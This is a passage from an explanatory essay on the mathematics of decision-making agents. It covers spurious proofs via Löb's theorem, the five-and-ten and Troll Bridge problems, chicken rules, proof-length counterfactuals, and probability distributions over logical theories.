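7. Steps 1 to 6 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can follow them. PA therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. The search finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, but this is true only because the proof leads it to take the $5. More thinking would not help, because the proof contains no mistake.

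*Embedded Agency* compares this with a person who knows they will take the $10 and wonders what would have happened if they had taken the $5. They may think of something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind. This does no harm, because they still see that the $5 is worse and take the $10. But the agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it never takes it.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation does not necessarily help. If it is 95 per cent certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same derivation can still work for the case in which it does.

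### How the order of the search matters

*Embedded Agency* concedes that its example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that treat their actions more evenly. For each action, such an agent goes down a list of possible utilities and records the first one that PA proves the action would yield. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Benson-Tilsen considers simple environments where the utility depends only on the action and PA can prove what each action leads to.

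He shows that the agent always records either the action's true utility or the first utility on that action's list. The true utility is always provable. If PA also proves a different one, the two results together imply that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every utility for that action, and the agent records whichever comes first on the list.

Suppose the list for the $10 note starts with 0 and the list for the $5 note starts with 5. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, it also proves that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent then records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5. So PA proves that if it is provable that the agent won't take the $10, then the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

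This derivation relies on the agent finding the proof of 0 before the proof of 10. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the derivation worked in either order, the same method would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Now suppose both lists start with 10, the best outcome. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent records 10 for it, as it would have done anyway. At worst it also records a spurious 10 for the $5. It still takes the $10 if it settles ties in favour of the $10. So a proof that the agent won't take the $10 no longer leads it to leave the $10, which removes the premise that Löb's theorem needs. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm escapes the five-and-ten problem in the same way. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, the algorithm finds the proof that this action leads to the best outcome before any proof that it leads to a bad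 one.

Benson-Tilsen also proved that, for agents of this design, the only way to guarantee the best result is to start every list with the best outcome. Suppose some lists start lower. If another action is really worth more than the lowest starting value, the agent will never take the action whose list starts there, however much that action is worth.

A search can also be biased in what it accepts as an answer. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a separate program gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides for itself. Action 1 yields 5 and anything else yields 10. The separate program looks only for a proof that taking action 1 yields 5 and not taking it yields at most 5. If this claim is provable, the agent takes action 1, which makes the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the claim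 is therefore provable. The agent ends up with 5, so giving it only valid proofs doesn't guarantee that it chooses the best action.

A comment headed *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher* says the danger arises because the separate program ignores the ordinary argument for the better action and the agent acts on whatever the program finds. A designer might introduce this bias unintentionally, for example by having the program start with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs.

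### Taking the action one has ruled out

An agent can also block spurious proofs with an explicit rule: if you prove that you will not take an action, take it. Vladimir Nesov devised this rule, and Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into the following algorithm:

1. If PA proves that A() doesn't return some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
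3. Return the action with the highest utility.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He applies the algorithm to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. PA proves from the environment's code alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields $42, the two figures would contradict each other, so PA could prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The first step would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, the agent finds only the true figures and takes one box. Slepnev first wrote that PA would be inconsistent if it proved the $42 figure, but a reader pointed out that it would only be unsound.

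The rule also blocks the derivation in the five-and-ten problem. Löb's theorem would apply if PA proved that the agent leaves the $10 whenever a proof exists that it leaves the $10. But under the rule, the agent takes the $10 if such a proof exists.

The supposition that the agent takes both boxes is false but consistent with PA, an advantage that earlier attempts to reason about untaken options lacked. We can prove that the agent won't take both boxes if we assume that PA is sound, but PA can't prove it. This is because A(), unlike an ordinary program, consults an oracle about what PA can prove, and PA can't confirm the oracle's answer when that answer is "no". The agent can therefore use all of classical logic to explore each option without running into a contradiction.

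### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. He also finds it unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is hard to adapt for agents that use probabilities. The natural equivalent would be to take any action with probability zero, but in at least one framework this rule may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

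The rule is also dangerous if one of the agent's axioms is false. Suppose a false axiom lets an agent prove that it will not launch a missile. The rule then requires it to launch the missile. Nobody worries much about the soundness of PA, but an agent acting in the real world would need many axioms about physics and other people, and some of them would probably be wrong.

The rule also creates a problem when the agent reasons about actions it doesn't take. Suppose the agent will take one box, and consider a theory that extends PA and contains the false statement that it takes both. In that theory, the agent must have a reason to take both. The calculation in steps 2 and 3 favours one box, so the reason must be the rule. The theory therefore also contains the false statement that PA proves the agent won't take both boxes. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because the contents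 of the boxes don't depend on what PA proves, but in other problems it can lead the agent to the wrong choice.

For example, suppose a box on the left contains $10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it is empty. A box on the right always contains $5. PA is sound, so it never proves that an agent won't take a box that the agent does take. Anyone who takes the left box therefore gets $10. But an agent that follows Slepnev's algorithm takes the right box. Let T be the sentence "if the agent takes the left box, then PA proves that it doesn't". The derivation is:

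1. Suppose PA proves T. Then PA also proves that taking the left box yields nothing.
2. Comparing nothing with $5, the agent would take the left box only if the rule made it do so.
3. The rule would do that only if PA proved that the agent doesn't take the left box. So T is true.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem PA proves T.

The agent therefore concludes that the left box would be empty, and takes the $5. It has not found two conflicting values for either box, so its search gives no sign of an error. The better-known Troll Bridge problem exploits the same weakness.

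### Oracles, chance and other agents

An agent needs an oracle for the halting problem to run any of these algorithms without limiting the search. The agent can use the oracle to check whether a program that searches for a proof, and stops only if it finds one, will ever stop. An ordinary computer can't replace the oracle, because the search may never end if there is no proof. Soares and Fallenstein consider the need for an oracle forgivable in a definition of the best action. An earlier version of the idea limited the length of the proofs instead of using an oracle. Slepnev objects that this limit is an arbitrary number that one can't derive from the environment's code.

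Chance is a more serious difficulty. The algorithm needs a proof that an action leads to a particular outcome, and there is no such proof if the outcome depends on a coin toss. In simple cases, one can avoid this by having the environment's program return an expected utility. Against the opponent who copies the agent 80 per cent of the time, the agent could then prove in PA what each action is worth on average. But this only works if the probabilities are part of the environment's code. An agent that is unsure about its environment would have to work out how likely each outcome is on the supposition that A() returns a given action. If it is certain that A() doesn't return that action, it has the same problem as EDT.

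PA may also be too weak to prove what an action leads to. An environment could reward one action if PA is consistent and another if it is not. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So PA proves no outcome for either action, and Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm returns whichever action comes first on its list. This environment is artificial, but Soares and Fallenstein expect the same difficulty when other agents search for proofs about what the agent will do. To predict an opponent that consults an oracle about PA, the agent may need to prove that the opponent finds no proof of some sentence. PA can't prove this. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that any sentence is unprovable would prove that PA is consistent.

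An exact copy doesn't cause this difficulty, because PA can prove that both players make the same move without proving which move it is. In the discussion below his post, Slepnev considered the prisoner's dilemma solved for players with identical algorithms and payoffs. He thought different algorithms would be moderately difficult to handle, and said of different payoffs that "we have no foothold at all".

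Even if PA proves an outcome for every action, the agent can do badly against someone who knows how it reasons. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's game, in which a human and an agent that follows UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and expects the agent to foresee this and settle for 1. The agent simulates him, proves that 1 yields $1 and that anything higher yields nothing, and writes 1.

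Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less money. None of the agent's proofs is spurious, since 1 is the best reply to 9. But the human wrote 9 because of what he believed about agents like this one. PA can prove from his code that he writes 9, so the 9 stays fixed whatever number the agent supposes it will write.

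## Do short proofs mark the real consequences?

A spurious proof has to show that the agent does not take some action, which usually takes many steps. A proof that follows the action through the environment's code can be much shorter. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a few lines are enough to prove that the opaque box is empty if the agent takes both boxes. To prove that the box is full if the agent takes both, one first has to prove that the agent takes only one, perhaps by running its whole algorithm, and then apply the principle of explosion. So perhaps "if A, then C" states a real consequence when it has a short proof that does not first refute A.

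### The conjecture

Scott Garrabrant made this into a conjecture in May 2015, at a workshop on decision theory held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit:

If the shortest proof of "if A, then C" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not C", then C is a real consequence of supposing A.

The "if" inside the quotation marks is again the "if" of elementary logic. Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. Nobody had a definition of "real consequence", so he relied on examples. "Much shorter" could mean half as long. He also didn't fix a proof system, because he didn't want a counterexample that depended on a statement having no proof in PA but a short one in a stronger system. The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't cover cases where the two proofs have similar lengths.

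One of his examples concerns P = NP. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of truth values makes a certain kind of logical formula true. If a computer can quickly check solutions to a problem, it can also quickly translate that problem into 3SAT. So there is a textbook proof that if 3SAT has a quick solution, then P = NP. If somebody proved that P = NP is false, it would also be a theorem that if 3SAT has a quick solution, then P = NP is false. But the proof of this second conditional would presumably have to include the disproof of P = NP, which would be much longer than the textbook proof. The conjecture therefore correctly favours the first conditional.

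Proof length is also less arbitrary than the heuristic Williamson describes. What people derive first depends on where they start, but the shortest proof in a given system is the same for everyone. However, the conjecture doesn't help with 289 and 290, because both derivations take only a few lines.

Without the comparison of lengths, we would be left with the rule that every provable implication is a real consequence. *Provability Counterfactuals vs Three* (2015), which grew out of the same workshop, checks this simpler rule against three axioms that Galles and Pearl proposed for causal interventions:

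- Effectiveness: A is a consequence of A.
- Composition: if B is a consequence of A, adding B to the supposition doesn't change what follows.
- Reversibility: if C follows from A and B together, and B follows from A and C together, then C follows from A alone.

Provable implications always satisfy the first two axioms but can violate the third. For example, PA may prove that each of two identical players cooperates if the other does, without proving that either cooperates. But satisfying the axioms means little, because if PA refutes A, it proves every implication that starts from A, and all three axioms hold trivially. In a causal model, a variable has only one value after an intervention, but the simpler rule doesn't require this.

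### Eisenstat's counterexample

Most people at the workshop suspected that the conjecture was false, but at first they couldn't find a good counterexample, and they nicknamed it "the Trolljecture". Sam Eisenstat then found one, which he presents in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The environment and the agent are these two programs:

```
U():
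    if A() = 2: return 5
    else if PA is consistent: return 10
    else: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10": return 1
    else: return 2
```

PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. In a slightly simplified form, the proof is:

1. Suppose A() = 1. By the agent's code, PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
2. PA can check that this proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent returns 1.
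3. So PA proves that U() = 10.
4. After action 1, the environment returns 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent, and U() = 0.

PA does not also prove that action 1 yields something other than 0. If it did, the two results together would refute A() = 1. By explosion, PA would then prove the sentence that the agent is looking for, and the agent would return 1, making PA's refutation of A() = 1 false.

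So one implication has a short proof and its opposite has no proof. The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5. According to the conjecture, if it had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Both conclusions seem wrong, because PA's consistency doesn't depend on what one program does, and since PA is consistent, the environment's code gives 10 for action 1.

Eisenstat accepts that someone might be unsure whether action 1 would yield 0 or 10, but he is surprised that a notion of counterfactual could be certain of 0. He blames the step from the action to the success of the proof search, which he calls "causally backwards" because the search determines the action. An intervention on a causal graph would cut the arrow from the search to the action, and he thinks logic does not yet have a good equivalent.

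The conclusion is hard to defend even as relative to the information in PA. PA can't prove its own consistency, so by that standard it should leave the payoff of action 1 open, and it doesn't. The earlier problem with $10 in the left box is a counterexample of the same kind, since PA proves that taking that box yields nothing and doesn't prove the opposite.

Eisenstat also gives a version that compares two existing proofs, rather than a short proof with one that doesn't exist. In this version, the agent only searches for proofs up to some length n. Any claim about what action 1 yields is now provable in PA, because a simulation of the agent shows that it takes action 2. But any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, which is roughly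 the number of digits in n. A large enough n can therefore make the gap between the two lengths as large as one likes.

### Holding consistency fixed

The counterexample relies on PA giving up its own consistency under the supposition. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding consistency to the axioms. The supposition goes in as another axiom, even if this makes the whole set inconsistent. Each statement C then gets a score:

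score of C = (length of shortest proof of not-C) / (length of shortest proof of not-C + length of shortest proof of C)

If the shortest proof of C has 100 lines and the shortest proof of not-C has 9,900, C scores 0.99.

In Eisenstat's example, the new axioms are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. Proving from the environment's code that the agent gets 10 takes only a few lines, while proving that it gets 0 requires the incompleteness theorem. So a payoff of 10 scores close to 1 and a payoff of 0 scores close to 0, as we want.

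The scores also become less extreme as the contradiction gets easier to find. If the shortest proof of a contradiction has length N, every score lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). For a contradiction three lines away, that is between 0.2 and 0.8. This fits the impression that a mathematician could say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3. But mathematicians reasoned quite coherently in naive set theory although a contradiction was only a few lines away, and the score can't explain how. The scores also aren't real probabilities. There seem to be cases where a statement scores about 2/3 but the two ways it could be true score about 6/11 and at least 1/4, which add up to more than 2/3.

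Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a version of the repair that adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency, and the post now has a note that its own version fails too. Let X be a statement with neither a short proof nor a short refutation. "The googolth digit of pi is odd" is presumably one. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b yields 5. The agent takes a if it finds a short proof that a yields 10, and otherwise takes b. It finds no such proof, so it takes b.

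Suppose the agent takes a. Then it must have found a proof that a yields 10, and since PA is sound, a does yield 10. This argument takes a few lines. Any proof that a yields 0 has to show that the digit is even, which takes far longer. So 10 scores better whatever the digit is. If we swap "odd" and "even" in the environment's code, we conclude by the same reasoning that the digit would have been even instead of odd. At least one of these conclusions must be wrong, since choosing a can't change a digit of pi.

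Eisenstat later said, in the discussion of *A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals*, that this counterexample was not deep, because it is easy to generate statements that are difficult to evaluate. The fault again lies in inferring, from an action, the mathematical fact that produced it. But we can't ban such inferences, because they are also how one works out what a closely related algorithm would do, as a comment below *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* points out. In the earlier example of two programs that both cooperate if N is prime, one can infer from the agent's defection that N is not prime, and from this that the stranger defects too. A ban would commit us to the graph where the stranger still cooperates.

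### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's first counterexample is better known in the form of a story. An agent would like to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses when PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0 and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10:

```
U():
    if A() = "cross":
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        else: return 10
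    else: return 0
```

Suppose the agent uses Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, which searches from the best outcome to the worst, and that it checks crossing before staying each time. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The derivation is:

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. PA easily proves that staying yields 0, so the search never gets as far as −10. The agent must have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
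3. This proof and S give different outcomes for crossing, so PA refutes crossing. By explosion, PA also proves that crossing yields 10, which is the first thing the agent looks for.
4. PA can check that the agent will find this proof, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So S is true.
6. PA can follow steps 1 to 5, so it proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

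The agent therefore stays where it is and gets 0. PA is consistent, so the bridge would have held.

The decision is understandable. This agent acts only on proofs, and since it can't prove that PA is consistent, it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode is strange, because we would expect it to have no view about that.

### An agent that weighs the risk

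An agent that uses probabilities should be able to do better. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will explode, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, which is much better than 0.

Consider an agent that trusts PA, in the sense that it gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 only to what PA refutes. It follows these rules:

1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
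2. If staying has probability 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking it. If there is a tie, stay.

The first two rules are the probabilistic version of playing chicken, and they ensure that the agent never has to condition on something with probability 0. The troll now blows up the bridge if rule 1 makes the agent cross, which would mean that PA had proved the agent wouldn't cross.

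Let S be the same sentence as before. If PA proves S, the agent is certain of S, so under rule 3 the expected utility is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The agent could then cross only because of rule 1, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proves S, S is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S. The agent is therefore certain that crossing would yield −10, and it stays.

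The sizes of the payoffs hardly matter. The agent would still refuse to cross for a gain of 10 if the explosion lost the agent only a millionth of a unit. Changing the tie-break doesn't help, because the troll can punish crossing on a tie as well. Practice doesn't help either. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random, and the troll also blows up the bridge on those random crossings. The agent may choose to cross many times safely, then find the proof and stop crossing.

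Abram Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that the real problem is that the agent refuses to cross the bridge whatever its initial beliefs. If it refused only because it thought PA was quite likely to be inconsistent, its refusal would be reasonable. He contrasts this agent with one that learns by trial and error and doesn't reason about proofs. A troll that punishes experiments can keep such a learner off the bridge if the learner starts out pessimistic, but a learner that starts out expecting the crossing to go well crosses, finds that it does, and keeps crossing.

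Löb's theorem is about everything PA can prove, while a real agent can find only some of those proofs, so the argument has a gap for agents with limited deduction. However, Eisenstat's version with a limit on proof length shows that a limit alone doesn't prevent this kind of reasoning, because the troublesome proof can be short enough to fit within it.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

The objection to the agent's reasoning is that it treats its action as a symptom, as EDT can do in the smoking lesion problem. Crossing is a sign that the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge because of that inconsistency. Staying put doesn't make PA consistent, just as giving up smoking doesn't remove the lesion.

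A chess player who reasoned like this would miss good moves. Suppose she sees that sacrificing her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She then thinks that only poor players sacrifice their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against it. Her mistake is to count the sacrifice as evidence of poor play before working out whether it is a good move.

But there is also a case for the agent. Anyone who knows its code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. An agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved that the bridge was safe. It would then have proved that PA is consistent, which is possible only if PA is inconsistent. So the agent has correctly deduced something about agents like itself. If we dislike the result, we should blame the agent's design. Similarly, an agent built to act only when it is certain of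 its own consistency would never act, even though it made no error.

This defence is fairly convincing for the agent that acts only on proofs, since it would have no good reason to cross. It is much weaker for the agent that uses probabilities, which could have crossed as a calculated risk and been left alone by the troll. This agent would cross only because of rule 1, but that is true only because it lets the proof of S settle its decision. An observer can rely on S as a prediction, but the agent is still deciding, and by relying on S it rules out the reason for crossing that would have made it safe.

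The rule about taking actions with probability 0 exposes agents to Troll Bridge. The problem is hard to escape because agents without some such rule are again exposed to spurious proofs, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Demski suggests blocking the step from "PA proves S" to "the agent would not choose to cross". Suppose the agent keeps a separate estimate of the value of crossing, and a proof of S doesn't automatically change it. If that estimate is 10, the agent would cross even if PA proved S. It would cross because crossing looked best, so the troll would do nothing. It no longer follows that S is true if PA proves it, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But then the estimate has to come from something other than proofs. Demski says he has not yet constructed a concrete solution.

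### Cutting lines of proof

Eisenstat's diagnosis suggests a more direct remedy, cutting steps out of proofs just as an intervention cuts arrows out of a causal graph. In one proposal, statements are the nodes of a graph and steps of inference are the lines between them. Ordinary proofs don't fit such a graph well, because a step can need several premises and there are usually many routes to the same statement, some of them circular. The proposal therefore uses a version of logic where every step replaces one statement with an equivalent one, so each line joins just two statements and one can follow it in either direction. A proof is a path that starts from a trivial truth.

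Changing a single statement would not be enough, because the same proofs could go through its double negation instead. So the proposal changes a whole set of statements at once. To find out whether E would be true:

1. Choose a set of statements, not including E, such that every proof of E passes through at least one of them. The set should contain nothing unnecessary.
2. Suppose that each statement in the set is true, or that its negation is.
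3. Cut the lines that lead to these statements and their negations from anything one can prove without using the set.
4. Look for paths from what one has supposed. If there is a path to E and none to a contradiction, E would be true.

The cuts are meant to stop the reasoner from rediscovering that its supposition is false. The proposal might also explain why short proofs often give the right answer. If a supposition is closer to its consequence than the axioms are, a search will probably derive the consequence from the supposition before it proves or disproves it from the axioms alone.

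But agents normally suppose a single statement, such as "the agent defects", and the proposal doesn't specify which other statements to reverse with it. In the example of the two programs that cooperate if N is prime, the stranger defects if we reverse "N is prime" along with the agent's move, and cooperates if we reverse only the move. For Eisenstat's agent, we would like to reverse the action and hold fixed that the proof search failed, but the definition doesn't pick out that set. The proposal leaves this unresolved, suggesting that a single supposition may not determine a unique answer and that the decision problem may have to supply the rest.

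## How can beliefs be spread over complete theories of logic?

The agent at Troll Bridge could treat crossing as a calculated risk only if it had a probability for the sentence "PA is inconsistent". An agent that is still deliberating likewise needs probabilities for sentences about its own output and the outputs of other programs. Logicians have a standard account of what such probabilities should look like, but it describes a reasoner with unlimited deduction.

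### Coherent assignments

Suppose an agent gives every sentence of a formal language a number from 0 to 1. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three conditions for such an assignment to be coherent:

1. A logical truth has probability 1.
2. Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
3. For any sentences A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

It follows that P(B) and P(not B) add up to 1, and that if A implies B, A can't be more probable than B.

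For example, let M be a particular hundred-digit number that the agent hasn't yet tried to divide by anything. The agent knows that any number divisible by 49 is also divisible by 7. Two sentences about M can be true or false together in four ways, and a coherent agent might give them these probabilities:

| "49 divides M" | "7 divides M" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.02 |
| True | False | 0 |
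| False | True | 0.12 |
| False | False | 0.86 |

The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the rows where it is true. "49 divides M" has probability 0.02, and "7 divides M" has probability 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14.

We can't fill in the table so that "49 divides M" gets 0.6 and "7 divides M" gets 0.5. An agent with those probabilities would also accept a pair of bets that is sure to lose it money. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 49 divides M, and sell for 50 cents a ticket worth a dollar if 7 divides M. These trades leave it 10 cents down, and it can't win that back, because whenever the ticket it bought pays a dollar, it owes a dollar on the ticket it sold. Yuan notes that arguments of this kind, which go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, can justify the conditions for coherence.

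Adding a third sentence to the table splits each row in two, and by the third condition the two new probabilities must add up to the old one. If we add every sentence of the language in this way, each row becomes an infinite list that marks every sentence true or false. The lists that contain a contradiction get no probability, and each of the others describes a complete theory. So every coherent assignment corresponds to a probability distribution over complete theories, and every such distribution gives a coherent assignment. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the theories that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein trace the study of probabilities on sentences back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964, and cite Gaifman for this correspondence.

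If a coherent agent is certain of PA, it gives all its probability to complete theories that extend PA. These theories agree on the output of every program that halts, so the agent must assign probability 0 or 1 to "7 divides M" and to any claim about a particular digit of pi. It can be unsure only about sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as "PA is consistent". If it comes to accept that sentence, it drops the theories that deny it. A limited agent, by contrast, can change its mind about M just by doing long division.

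### What no program can compute

No program can compute an assignment that is both coherent and certain of PA. To see why, suppose that some program could, and write another program, D, that contains a description of itself and works as follows:

1. Compute the probability of the sentence "D returns 1".
2. If it is more than 0.5, return 0. Otherwise, return 1.

D always halts, so PA proves which value it returns. If D returns 0, PA refutes "D returns 1", so that sentence should have probability 0. But D returns 0 only if the assignment gives the sentence a probability above 0.5. If D returns 1, the sentence should have probability 1, but D returns 1 only if the assignment gives it 0.5 or less. The assignment is therefore wrong about D in both cases.

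A similar argument shows that no program can sort sentences into two groups with all of PA's theorems in one and all the sentences PA refutes in the other, even if the remaining sentences can go in either group. *Embedded Agency* concludes that we have to choose between a distribution that no program can compute and one that is inconsistent with the theory.

Some philosophers had already relaxed the rules for other reasons. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a person's probabilities need to respect an implication only once the person has proved it. In 1983, Daniel Garber let agents be unsure of sentences of the form "T implies E", so that agents could learn these sentences like other facts. He wanted to explain how scientists become more confident in a theory when they discover that it accounts for something they already knew.

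The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example of such a discovery in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone is 50 per cent sure of their formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. They already know the area of a flat ring, and they discover that their formula gives this area when the height is zero. A correct formula is certain to pass this test, and Corfield supposes there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong and would pass anyway. Their confidence should therefore rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. A coherent reasoner would learn nothing from the test, because it would already have known the result.

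These proposals let an agent be unsure of an implication before proving it, but they don't specify how unsure it should be. The agent needs a prior, a distribution to start from, to determine that.

### Building a theory at random

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a prior in 2012 that builds a theory one random sentence at a time:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
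2. Keep it if it is consistent with every sentence kept so far. Otherwise, throw it away.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. Every sentence comes up repeatedly, so the process keeps any sentence that stays consistent with the list. If a sentence becomes inconsistent with the list, its negation follows from the list, and the process keeps the negation. The result is a complete theory, so the probabilities are coherent. To give PA's axioms probability 1, we can start with them on the list.

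The probabilities depend on the length of the sentences. Suppose the list already implies that exactly one of A, B and C is true. If all three are equally long, each has a probability of 1/3. But if A is much shorter than the others, the process will usually decide A first. If it is about as likely to draw A as "not A", A gets a probability of about 1/2, leaving about 1/4 each for B and C. A therefore gains probability because it happens to have a short name, which is different from the seemingly reasonable preference for short theories.

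The process also has trouble with theories that need infinitely many axioms, such as PA, which has a separate induction axiom for each property that its language can express. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified prior that draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process adds the whole list if it is consistent with what it already has. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the modified prior can give all of PA's axioms together a positive probability. An agent could then come to believe PA without having it built in. But *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this prior doesn't learn from ordinary observations as well as Ray Solomonoff's idealised method for predicting sequences. The argument is a sketch with an acknowledged gap at the end.

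Nobody can run Demski's process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski gives a way to estimate the probability of a sentence A by running an approximate version many times. After each draw, the program looks for a contradiction for one unit of time on the first run, two units on the second, and so on. If it finds one, it removes the sentence it just drew. Each run ends when the program draws A or "not A" without finding a contradiction, and the estimate is the proportion of runs that ended with A.

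Many early runs will end with inconsistent lists. But any contradiction takes only a finite time to find, so inconsistent lists become rare in later runs, and the estimate converges to the true probability. The prior is therefore computably approximable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to it. The program generally can't compute how close each estimate is, because then it could compute the prior.

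### From instances to universal claims

Seeing many black ravens and no others should make someone more confident that all ravens are black. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a prior that allows this kind of learning and agrees with deductive logic when all the probabilities are 0 or 1. One of their conditions comes from Gaifman. It requires a universal claim to be as probable as its instances in the limit:

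P(every number has F) = the limit of P(every number up to n has F) as n grows.

The nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot held that events of probability zero do not happen. Hutter and colleagues infer that anything possible should have a probability above zero. This matters for learning because no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

A strong version of Cournot's principle requires every sentence that is true in some model to have a positive probability, and Hutter and colleagues show that this conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, PA proves of each number that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction. An agent certain of PA is therefore certain of every instance, so Gaifman's condition requires it to be certain that PA is consistent. But "PA is inconsistent" is true in some models of PA, so the strong principle requires that sentence to have a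 positive probability. Hutter and colleagues adopt a weaker version of the principle and prove that some priors meet all their criteria.

Demski's prior does not satisfy Gaifman's condition. Sampling that starts with PA's axioms may still draw and keep the sentence "PA is inconsistent", so the agent's confidence that PA is consistent is less than 1. Checking instances of the consistency claim can't raise this confidence, because the agent is already certain of all of them.

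Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computably approximable prior satisfies the condition. According to the abstract in *New report* (2014), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they consider an agent that becomes certain of every true claim of the form "every number has F", where a computer can check whether any given number has F. Under some plausible coherence conditions, such an agent gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true claims of the more complex form "for every n there is an m such that…".

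A self-referential sentence shows why. Suppose a program keeps revising its estimates, and they converge to a coherent assignment that is certain of PA and of every true claim of the simpler form. Let S be the sentence "after every stage, there is a later stage at which the estimate for S is below 0.01". Then:

1. Suppose S is false. Then from some stage k onwards, the estimate for S is always at least 0.01.
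2. A computer can check this claim one stage at a time, so it is a true claim of the simpler form, and its probability converges to 1.
3. The claim implies that S is false, so the probability of S converges to 0.
4. The estimate for S must therefore eventually fall below 0.01 and stay there, which contradicts step 1.
5. So S is true. The estimate for S falls below 0.01 again and again, and can't converge to anything higher than 0.01.

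So the agent ends up at least 99 per cent confident that S is false, although S is true. We could replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number.

The agent's probability for S also violates Gaifman's condition. Each instance of S is the claim that, for a particular stage, some later stage has an estimate below 0.01. Each instance can be proved in PA by running the program until such a stage appears. The agent is therefore certain of every instance but gives S itself a probability of at most 0.01. Soares and Fallenstein report that, as a consequence, no program can approximate the prior that Hutter and colleagues defined.

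Gaifman's condition may be too strong for arithmetic. An agent that is certain of PA is certain of the arithmetical facts that a computer can check. If it also satisfies the condition, that certainty extends to every true sentence of arithmetic, by applying the condition once for each "every" or "some" in the sentence. Its prior would then describe mathematical truth, with no uncertainty left. The condition is more useful in languages that also describe physical things, such as ravens.

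### Discarding assignments

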